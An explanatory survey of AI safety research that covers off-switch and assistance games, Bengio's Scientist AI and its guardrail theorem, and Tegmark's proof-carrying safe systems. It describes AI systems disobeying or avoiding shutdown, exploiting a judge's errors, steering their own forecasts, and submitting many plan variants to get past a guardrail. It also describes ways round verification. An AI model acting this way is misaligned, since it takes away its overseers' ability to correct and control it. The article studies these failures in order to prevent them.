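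The faulty robot always takes the risky action. It disobeys even when it is completely unsure which of the two values applies, because both are higher than 1. It causes the loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, so the human can expect an average result of −1.05 at best, whatever orders she gives. An off switch makes no difference if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because shutting down is a waste according to the faulty formula.

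Carey then hard-wired the robot to obey the switch. A person who always orders the safe action, and orders a shutdown if the robot does anything else, now gets a payoff of 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. This can also fail if the robot finds a way to avoid situations in which anyone can press the switch. Carey proposed a small shutdown module that engineers could verify on its own, in a system with no incentive to remove it. He thought researchers could probably describe such a system as an assistance game, so he objected to relying on the theorem, not to the whole approach.

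The 10% error rate is invented, but sign errors do happen. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of a reward while training a language model, and it learned to write the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down most heavily. The researchers were asleep during training, so they found out only after it had finished.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate over whether a robot's freedom to disobey is good or bad. Smitha Milli, with Russell and others, had shown that a robot with correct beliefs serves people at least as well when it sometimes overrides their orders as when it always follows them. Carey's examples don't contradict this, because the robots in them have incorrect beliefs. People can't tell from the outside which kind of robot they have, which is a strong reason to want an off switch that works for both.

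### When the machine knows more than the person

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, removes that assumption and studies what happens when each player sees something the other doesn't.

In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

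| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide knowing only her own version. On version 1.0, saying yes is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The expected result is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So even an assistant with exactly the same goal as a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without giving her the chance to stop it.

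Garber and colleagues found cases in which either obvious remedy, telling the person more or telling the assistant less, makes the assistant defer less often. They also proved that an assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. This is troubling because people most want an off switch for systems that know far more than they do. If either side can communicate everything it has seen, the other can safely make the decision, but a person may not be able to follow everything an advanced system has seen.

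*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) relaxes further assumptions. Neth points out that the robot defers because it values information, but that a robot can make decisions in a reasonable way without always valuing information. For example, a robot that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free evidence because the evidence could mislead it. The robot would also have to be certain that it will always revise its beliefs by the laws of probability, which is too hard for any computer to do exactly in large problems.

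Neth's simpler point is that the robot could mishear the person's answer. He considers an assistant that estimates a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the assistant always hears the answer correctly. If it mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better.

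Uncertainty can still be necessary, though these results show that it isn't sufficient. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), if the human reasons imperfectly, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Carey and Tom Everitt listed sufficient conditions in *Human Control* (2023). Among other things, the person must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown, and the robot must know what the person has observed. Nobody could guarantee either condition outside a laboratory.

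### Building houses in Minecraft

For almost a decade, researchers studied assistance games mostly on paper or in tiny simulated worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Yudkowsky had also argued that nobody knew how to make a modern neural network play one. Russell replied in 2022 that future systems might combine neural networks with older methods. He gave the example of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves.

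Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues built a system of this kind in *AssistanceZero* (2025). Their assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, following a blueprint that only the person can see. The space holds 1,100 blocks, and there are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The person and the assistant each gain a point for every correct change to a block and lose a point for every incorrect one.

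A standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and earned penalties, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues designed AssistanceZero to separate predicting from acting. Its neural network estimates which block belongs in each place, what the human will do next, how good the situation is and which action looks promising. A search procedure then uses these estimates to try out sequences of actions before the assistant moves. Working with the same simulated human, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%.

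The assistant also needed a realistic simulated human to practise with. Simulated players that always chose the best move built much faster than real people and predicted real people's actions badly. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, trained a model to imitate them, and combined that model with some planning. They then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like today's language models.

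| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Then trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

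AssistanceZero had some advantage in the comparison because it practised in a simulator that scored every move against the true blueprint, whereas the imitating assistant learned how to help from a handful of recorded sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chatbots with people's ratings. They didn't test that method because, they explain, it is hard to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful.

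The experiment is good evidence that assistance games can work with neural networks on a large problem, but it provides little evidence about control. The assistant had no off switch to disable, and every goal was an arrangement of blocks that it could represent, so the failures that worry Yudkowsky and Carey couldn't arise. To help PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a small change to the shared reward, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

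They also sketch how to apply the method to language models. Each message would count as an action, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Since the task would be unclear at first, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions. Fooling the user wouldn't help, because the judge would know the real task. But the judge's verdict would be a fixed objective, and a capable assistant might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, though tests can leave out things the user cares about.

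Two papers from July 2026 return to theory. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* studies games where the human and the robot take turns. The human's best action depends on what the robot currently believes, and what the robot should learn from that action depends on how the human would have acted if she had wanted something else. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* considers a human and an assistant who play many rounds while the human's preferences change. It introduces "assistance regret", a measure of how well the two do together. Its model fixes the whole sequence of preferences before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can alter them. Real assistants may be able to change people's preferences. In *Human Compatible*, Russell worried that social media algorithms already have an incentive to change what people want so that people become easier to satisfy.

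## Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants the most capable part of an AI system to pursue no goals, whereas Russell wants machines to pursue people's preferences while staying unsure what those preferences are. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements are to be true, and separate code that people can read would determine what to do with the estimates. In July 2026, Bengio and his collaborators published a mathematical argument that training such a system is unlikely to produce a dangerous one, but the argument depends on two quantities that nobody has measured.

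### From causal graphs to a safety plan

Bengio had worked for years on how neural networks could learn about cause and effect. A causal model can be drawn as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and the same data usually fit many graphs. With ten variables, there are about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways to draw the arrows without creating a loop, which is too many to check one by one.

In 2021 Bengio helped introduce generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce each candidate with a probability proportional to its score. The following year Tristan Deleu, Bengio and others used one to propose causal graphs, with a score that reflected how well each graph explained the data.

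Suppose three theories score 4, 3 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the score, so it would converge on the first theory. A GFlowNet would produce the three theories 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time. If only the second theory implies that a drug is poisonous, a system that relies on the first would estimate no risk, while one that averages over all three would estimate the risk at 37.5%.

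In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues turned this way of handling uncertainty into a plan for AI safety. They argued that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways to affect the world. They wanted to keep the intelligence, limit the affordances and remove the goals. They traced unwanted goals to reinforcement learning and imitation of people, as Bengio did again in his later blog post.

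The Scientist AI that Bengio and his colleagues proposed had a world model that generated causal theories and an inference machine that answered questions by averaging over them. They hoped people would use it to speed up science, check the actions of other AI systems, and study how to build smarter systems safely.

Researchers had long discussed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Much of that work was about confining an oracle that might already have goals, whereas Bengio wants to train one that never acquires any.

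The 2025 paper contained no equations. Seventeen months later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplied definitions and a theorem. Ten of its 16 authors work at Bengio's laboratory, LawZero. In this version, a neural network called the Predictor estimates probabilities, and another component, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses for it to consider.

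### Keeping claims apart from facts

A model that learns to predict text learns what people write, including their mistakes, lies and flattery. Bengio's team would therefore rewrite the text before training, a step they call contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a source said something at a particular time. For example, a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is accelerating upward becomes the true statement that the society made this claim in 2025.

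The truth of the claim itself becomes a latent variable, which nobody observes directly but which may help explain the data. Whenever a record states that someone claimed *x*, the Explainer must include "*x* is true" among the possible explanations. This gives the Predictor practice at judging truth even in subjects where the data contain few direct measurements.

Suppose a new drug has a 10% chance of working. Its maker would be 95% likely to announce success if the drug worked and 80% likely if it didn't, so an announcement raises the chance that it works only to 12%. An independent laboratory would be 90% likely to report success if the drug worked and 5% likely if it didn't, so its report alone would raise the chance to 67%. The Predictor should learn to give the laboratory's report much more weight, even though both sources make the same claim.

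In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with statements that the Earth is flat. Ordinary training would push a model toward repeating them. With contextualized data, the Predictor would mainly learn about the people who say such things.

Bengio's team lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it, and their examples don't separate facts from claims consistently. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. In the formal paper, the team records published scientific theories as claims but lists "The Earth orbits the Sun" among the verified facts. Somebody will have to decide which parts of science are settled enough to count as facts, and a mistake would affect everything the Predictor infers from them.

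The Predictor must also interpret "*x* is true" as people do, not as "people usually say *x*". Bengio and colleagues expect it to do so because a statement has to fit with its paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and with relevant measurements. They present this as an assumption and suggest testing it with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone said.

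### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor, *Q*, receives a statement *y* and some context *x* and returns the probability that *y* is true. In LawZero's example, it gives rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 a probability of 5%. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior:

*P*<sub>n</sub> = *P*<sub>0</sub>( · | *D*<sub>n</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>0</sub> is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data, and *D*<sub>n</sub> is a dataset of *n* contextualized records. The vertical bar means "given", and the dot stands for whatever statement someone asks about. The intended prior favours short theories by halving a theory's starting probability for each extra bit of description. If one theory is ten bits longer than another, it therefore has to make the data about a thousand times more probable for the two to end up equally probable.

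Nobody can compute *P*<sub>n</sub> exactly, because that would require averaging over every possible theory. Developers would instead train the network to reduce a loss, *J*, that reaches zero only when all the network's answers match *P*<sub>n</sub>. More computing power should bring the Predictor closer to *P*<sub>n</sub>, while more data would change *P*<sub>n</sub>.

Bengio's team calls the Predictor honest, even if its answers are wrong, as long as they depend only on the prior, the data and the model, and not on the effects they might have.

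The network's immediate answer resembles a quick intuition. The Explainer adds slower reasoning by proposing statements relevant to the question. If someone asks whether a bridge will fail this year, for example, the Explainer might propose that its cables are corroded. The Predictor might then give corrosion a probability of 30%, and failure a probability of 10% if the cables are corroded and 0.1% if they are not. The overall probability of failure is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 3.1%. Users could also see the statement about corrosion and question it.

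Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the Explainer to be trustworthy. They compare it to someone who offers a proof to a limited but reliable checker. A misleading argument should do little harm if the Predictor gives its steps low probabilities. The Explainer could still make an answer worse by leaving out corrosion, since the system would then have to rely on the Predictor's intuition.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

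LawZero illustrates the danger of a forecaster who can influence the outcome by imagining a Brazil footballer who has to predict his team's results. He can make sure his forecast is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. An AI system rewarded in training for forecasts that came true might learn to do something similar.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this. The training process may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. This applies to the loss, the rule for adjusting the weights and the choice of which saved version to keep.

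The requirement rules out reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. It also rules out letting a model act in the world and rewarding the results. Developers can't choose the version whose forecasts came true most often after release, because a forecast can come true by influencing events. They can still use a score that measures only how well a theory explains a fixed dataset, and a GFlowNet might be trained with such a score.

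The Predictor may also learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers. If people later observe those consequences, developers can add them as ordinary records to the dataset for a new training run. But the requirement could be difficult to follow over several generations of a product. A company that drops cautious versions because customers dislike them is selecting Predictors by their effects, even if every training run follows the rules.

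The formal definition uses symmetry. Possible futures that the prior treats as equally likely can be reshuffled without changing the past, and training is consequence-invariant if it treats every Predictor the same as its reshuffled counterpart. For example, a number might start at zero and move up or down by one at each step, with published forecasts influencing its direction. A Predictor whose forecasts pull the number toward +5 has a mirror image that pulls it toward −5, and consequence-invariant training can't favour either.

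However, a Predictor that pulls the number toward zero is its own mirror image, so the definition does not exclude it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on the number of such symmetries, which they have not analysed, and that the property is hard to test from a system's behaviour. The mirror image is obvious in the random walk, but it is much less clear what the mirror image of a pandemic would be.

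### The guardrail

A Predictor without goals would give the same answer whether it helped a doctor or a poisoner. The system therefore needs a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an answer and withholds the answer if that risk is too high.

The designers first specify a harmful event, *H*. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail queries the Predictor for the probability of *H* if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts each probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and subtracts the second result from the first. If the difference reaches a chosen threshold, the system returns "noprediction".

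Suppose the probability of harm is 0.02 if the answer is released and 0.001 if it is withheld. The log-odds are −3.89 and −6.91, so the excess is about 3.0. The table shows the result with a threshold of 1.

| Probability of harm if released | Probability of harm if withheld | Excess log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 3.0 | Withheld |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.7 | Released |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 1.1 | Withheld |
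| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.98 | Released |

A threshold of 1 lets an answer multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7. The last two rows show why this can be a poor rule. The guardrail withholds an answer that adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk, but releases one that adds 20 points because the risk in that case was already high. Designers could lower the threshold or add a limit on the absolute increase.

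In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the probability at 55%. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

Answers that each pass the guardrail can also add up to a much larger risk. If five answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.7 and their effects accumulate, the total increase is 3.5. This multiplies the odds by 33, which would raise a risk of 0.1% to about 3.2%. Bengio's team sets a separate limit for the whole deployment but leaves open how to divide it among individual answers.

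The rule also assumes that not answering is safe. This is reasonable when someone asks about toxins, but not when a doctor needs to know at once whether two drugs interact.

Someone also has to define *H*. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm a powerful optimizer couldn't exploit would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough here, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it, and the Predictor isn't trained to pursue any goal based on it. If the definition is ambiguous, the Predictor should give some weight to every plausible reading, including the more alarming ones.

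### How likely is training to produce a dangerous Predictor?

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so it would let dangerous answers through if the Predictor consistently underestimated harm. Theorem 5.26 puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if the answers that pass its guardrail would together raise the log-odds of *H* by more than the limit for the whole deployment.

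The proof sorts all possible Predictors into bands with similar loss. Two quantities then determine the limit:

- *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random.
- *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

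If at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training raises that share at most a hundredfold, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 10,000. If training could raise the share a millionfold, the limit would be 100%, and the theorem would be uninformative.

The proof takes a few lines. Within each band, the share of dangerous Predictors can't exceed the product of the two quantities, so neither can the average over all bands. Showing that the product is small is the difficult part.

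Bengio's team argues that dangerous Predictors are rare because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical replies to each. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. If one Predictor in 100 made any particular mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

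An appendix makes a similar argument with geometry. Suppose a Predictor's errors can point in 10,000 independent directions and only ten of these matter for a particular harm. If all directions are equally likely, those ten on average account for 0.1% of the total squared error. The probability that they account for 10% or more is below 10<sup>−790</sup>. In real networks, though, some directions are much more likely than others.

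The second premise is that training doesn't favour dangerous Predictors. Training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't directly select for Predictors that cause *H*. It might still favour them by accident if they shared some property that the learning algorithm responds to. Consequence-invariance makes a large *C*<sub>bad</sub> less likely but doesn't prove that it is small.

Bengio's team says researchers can't compute either quantity directly in practice. Sampling random networks wouldn't reveal much about the bands that matter most, because a network with random weights almost never predicts well. Researchers could refute a claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many of them in one band, but a failed search wouldn't prove the claim.

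Another, simpler result doesn't depend on *C*<sub>bad</sub>. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches *P*<sub>n</sub>, and the system becomes about as safe as it would be with perfect Bayesian estimates. But this assumes that perfect estimates would be safe enough, and it offers no protection during training.

The theorem covers only danger that comes from the Predictor itself. It excludes misuse of an honest Predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, hostile queries, and groups of interacting Predictors. It also measures danger by *P*<sub>n</sub>, not by what would really happen. If nothing in the data suggested that a new virus was deadly, the system could release instructions for making it and still count as safe.

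### Errors with a common cause

The figure of 10<sup>−20,000</sup> is misleading if the mistakes have a common cause. A neural network that wrongly learns to ignore slow psychological harm could misjudge all 10,000 replies for that one reason. If one Predictor in 1,000 had this flaw, and the flaw was enough to make the chatbot dangerous, *R*<sub>shell</sub> would be at least 0.001.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't assume independence, because *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the actual share of dangerous Predictors, whatever the cause of their errors. They also require training to include enough questions about safety, so a Predictor with a broad blind spot should have a higher loss and fall into a different band.

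This defends the theorem but not the tiny number. *R*<sub>shell</sub> comes from the worst band, so moving dangerous Predictors to another band doesn't remove them from the calculation. A more detailed version of the theorem helps because it weights each band by the probability that training reaches it, and successful training should move out of the high-loss bands. The greatest concern is a blind spot that hardly affects the loss, perhaps because it involves situations that rarely appear in the training questions. The paper concedes that its argument for rarity can fail in such a case.

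A network might also give innocent explanations while a hidden process inside it pursued a goal. Bengio's team argues that such a process would either show up in the Explainer's statements or produce a consistent pattern of errors, which the theorem already covers. They admit that a network may hold information it can't express in words, so they haven't fully solved the problem of extracting what it has learned.

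### Predictions that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, but a 90% chance if its depositors panic, which they will do if a published forecast puts the risk above 50%. A published forecast of either 10% or 90% would then be correct, so whoever chooses between them influences whether the bank fails.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world, for example because someone deleted it immediately. This removes any incentive to steer events, but the forecast may be wrong once people see it.

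The 2026 design treats publication as an action whose effects the Predictor can estimate. The surrounding code, called the scaffold, searches for a forecast that stays correct after publication. If it finds several, it follows a written rule that people can inspect, such as picking the one with the lowest probability of harm. In the bank example, it would publish 10%. If no forecast stays correct, it can pick the one that comes closest.

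The scaffold still influences whether the bank survives, but people can at least read and dispute the rule it follows. The scaffold's choice is only as good as the Predictor's estimate of how depositors would react, and before release there is little evidence of how people respond to the Predictor's forecasts. The proposed remedy is to include artificial examples in the training data. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

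### Turning the Predictor into an agent

A user could write a simple program that turns even a perfectly disinterested Predictor into an agent. The program would ask the Predictor which action a capable agent would take to achieve some goal, carry out that action, add the result to the next question and repeat. The resulting system could be as dangerous as any other agent, even though its goal came from the user.

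Bengio's team acknowledged this in 2025 and proposed using another copy of the Scientist AI to block risky questions and answers. They added that technical measures wouldn't be enough without laws and international agreements. Fornasiere and colleagues want restricted access and suggest that a public version might accept only factual questions and refuse to say how agents would behave, so a user couldn't ask what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug.

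This kind of refusal rule would block many useful questions, since forecasts about politics or business depend on what people will do. It would also do little to stop someone who obtained the weights and ran the Predictor without a guardrail.

Bengio's team wants to allow some agents, partly because a system that only answers questions may lose out to competitors that can act. In their design, the scaffold can take proposed actions from an untrusted AI agent and use the Predictor to reject dangerous ones. The whole system would then be an agent, but the Predictor would still have no goals. The Predictor could use search engines and other tools to answer a question more accurately, but developers could not train it on the effects of its actions, because that would bring back the incentives the design is meant to remove.

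The theorem offers much less assurance about this arrangement because it assumes that nothing in training favors harmful errors, while an agent trying to get a plan past the guardrail has a reason to look for them. Suppose the guardrail wrongly accepts one dangerous plan in 10,000. An agent that submits 10,000 independent variations of a dangerous plan has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues said that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, but their 2026 proof leaves the safety of such combined systems to future work.

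An agent also needs something safe to do when the guardrail rejects its plan. A chatbot can give no answer, but a self-driving car can't safely do nothing while overtaking a lorry.

### Experiments and timing

The July 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves empirical tests of contextualization, the Predictor's confidence and the theorem's premises to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues say the system is still under development and that they plan to evaluate each component at increasing scales.

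The older methods behind Scientist AI have some experimental support. Researchers have used GFlowNets to approximate the probabilities of different causal models, but Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these experiments covered only specialised problems, with short theories and much smaller networks than frontier developers use. No one had yet shown that the methods would work on a larger scale.

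It also isn't clear that a Scientist AI could match ordinary language models. Bengio's team argues that contextualization adds information to the text without removing any, so in principle the same amount of data and computing power should be enough to recover a language model's predictions. They call this an engineering requirement and haven't verified it.

Even a successful design could arrive too late, so the 2025 paper proposes developing a quick version and a slow version at the same time. The quick version would be an existing frontier model adapted into a guardrail that generates explanations and estimates the risk of an action. The slow version would be a Scientist AI trained from scratch, which should give stronger guarantees.

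This is a sensible hedge, but the quick version would lack some of the intended protection because it would start from a model that had already learned to imitate people and perhaps to please them. The 2026 design starts from random weights to avoid these tendencies. Bengio and colleagues still see value in retraining an existing language model on contextualized data with their new objective. Comparing the retrained model with the original could show whether their method makes a model safer and better at reasoning, long before anyone can afford to train a large Scientist AI from scratch.

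## Max Tegmark, Scott Aaronson and methods from physics and theoretical computer science

Bengio's theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous system. Max Tegmark, a physicist, wants stricter assurance. He proposes that people run a powerful AI system only after a computer has checked a proof that the system meets a safety requirement. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, doubts that anyone can state the most important safety requirement mathematically. He looked for smaller problems he could define exactly, and his best-known result is a way to hide a statistical signal in text that a language model generates.

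### From galaxies to neural networks

Tegmark studied economics and physics in Stockholm, earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 1994 and worked in Munich and Princeton before becoming a professor at MIT. He became known partly for measuring how galaxies cluster, and he had done little research on AI when he co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014.

Tegmark's MIT group later began applying methods from physics to machine learning. One of its programs, AI Feynman, searches for a short formula that fits the data, much as a physicist looks for a law behind measurements. In his profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, he says the group uses physics and information theory to make neural networks easier to understand. He would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove that it was beneficial, because however smart it is, "it can't do the impossible".

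### Software that carries its own proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that training a model to behave well can't protect people from someone who wants it to behave badly. An anonymous programmer had already turned a chatbot with published weights into "Chaos-GPT", whose goal was to destroy humanity.

They propose instead that powerful software carry a proof that it meets a written specification, and that chips run only software that has one. DNA synthesisers and drones would also require a proof before acting. AI could write both the software and the proof, but people would control the specification and the program that checks the proof.

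Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the software itself to be a neural network, because a network's inner workings are too messy to verify. They argue that networks are valuable because they learn well. Once a network has learned a good method, AI could rewrite that method as ordinary code, and the code should run just as fast.

The following year, the two men joined Bengio, Russell and 13 others in proposing a broader approach called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask for three things:

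- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can check.

The approach can accommodate the other scientists' ideas. Bengio's methods for weighing many theories could supply a world model, and a specification could require the machine to be provably beneficial to the human in Russell's assistance game.

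### A DNA synthesiser with one forbidden sequence

A DNA synthesiser builds strands from four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Suppose one short sequence, GATTACA, is dangerous. Real dangerous sequences are much longer, but the reasoning is the same.

In the world model, each command adds the requested letter to the end of the strand and changes nothing else. The safety specification is that no strand may ever contain GATTACA. The control program checks the last six letters of the strand and the next letter in the order, and stops if together they spell GATTACA.

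The verifier then needs a proof that the program always meets the specification. The proof has two steps:

1. An empty strand doesn't contain GATTACA.
2. If a strand doesn't contain GATTACA, adding a letter can create it only at the very end, and the program blocks exactly that case.

The strand therefore stays safe after every letter, however long the order is. Testing could never establish this, because there are about 1.1 trillion possible 20-letter orders alone.

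Few systems are this simple, so Dalrymple and colleagues rank weaker and stronger versions of each part.

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have audited | Models proven consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of a panel of judges | Handwritten rules for a few properties | Everything people want, in every context |
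| Verifier | Improvised tests | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | A proof that people can read and check |

The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong about any one step with probability at most ε, a plan of *n* steps that is proven safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the synthesiser's model is wrong about one letter in 10,000, the guarantee for an order of 1,000 letters is about 90%. For 10,000 letters it falls to 37%, so even a very accurate model gives weak assurance over a long sequence of actions.

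### Why checking a proof is easier than finding it

The hard part of the synthesiser proof was finding a fact that stays true after every letter. Once someone has found it, anyone can check the two steps.

The same is true of much longer proofs. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Finding a proof means searching through possible strings, and with just two choices for each symbol, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> strings of 100 symbols. Splitting the problem into two independent proofs of 50 symbols reduces the search to about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> strings, which is why mathematicians and programmers divide large proofs into smaller ones.

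This difference lets people use a proof from an AI system they don't trust. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a mathematical proof checker that is only 300 lines long. A superintelligent system could write a proof too long for anyone to read, but the checker would reject it if any step were invalid. People would still have to trust the checker, the hardware running it, the specification and the world model.

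Tegmark and Omohundro claim that proof is the only reliable way to ensure safety. They argue that any computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a hostile superintelligence may find that sequence. The argument is correct for an exact description of a machine. But a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

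### Turning trained networks into readable programs

Tegmark's group tested one part of the plan, the conversion of a trained network into ordinary code. In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues trained small networks on 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers or keeping a running total. Each network read a list one item at a time and updated an internal state. For each task, the group searched for the smallest network that made no mistakes in testing.

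The weights of such a network usually look random, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Michaud and colleagues transformed the weights into a simpler equivalent set, much as a physicist picks the coordinates that make a problem easiest. After this step, the code they extracted from a network that added up the last five numbers just stored five numbers and added them, whereas the code extracted without it was full of constants such as 198 and 483.

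They then looked for patterns in the internal states. In the network that added binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, matching the four possible combinations of two binary digits, the one to write down and the one to carry. An automated search found short formulas for updating both digits, which produced a Python program that adds numbers the way children learn to, from right to left with a carry.

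The method, called MIPS, produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 when given examples and asked to write a program directly.

| | GPT-4 Turbo solved it | GPT-4 Turbo failed |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS solved it | 19 | 13 |
| MIPS failed | 11 | 19 |

The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is not very informative, because the model was given one short input list with the matching output and had three attempts, while each MIPS network trained on at least 40 million examples. Michaud and colleagues only wanted to know whether their method could solve some problems that a language model couldn't.

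The 30 failures matter more for safety. Michaud and colleagues had left out every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in almost half the cases they had a working network that they couldn't turn into code. Some networks were too noisy, and others stored information as continuous quantities that the method couldn't interpret.

For binary addition, the researchers used a verification tool to prove that the extracted program works for numbers of any length. This took them from a trained network to proven code, but they did the proof by hand, and the program was only about a dozen lines long. The internal state of their largest network had 81 numbers, while frontier models have billions of weights.

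Tegmark and Michaud later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It surveys unsolved problems in understanding how networks compute. The 2024 study didn't cover attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to one another. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), which cites the 2024 study, addresses attention.

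### What the proof leaves out

A customer could defeat the GATTACA synthesiser by ordering GATT and ACA separately and joining them in a test tube. Or he could order TGTAATC, the complementary strand, and use it as a template to make GATTACA. The proof would still be valid either way, but the world model describes only the machine, not what people do with its products. The designers could add TGTAATC to the specification, but to stop people joining fragments, they would also have to know what each customer had ordered elsewhere.

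Critics raised this kind of objection before either proposal appeared. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove an AI system safe unless it was a hypothetical one that needed an infeasible amount of computing power. He added that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

Details that a model leaves out are a bigger problem than future revisions to physics, which probably matter little because today's theories are extremely accurate for ordinary machines. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. For instance, rapidly reading one row of a memory chip can change data stored in the next row, even if the software is flawless.

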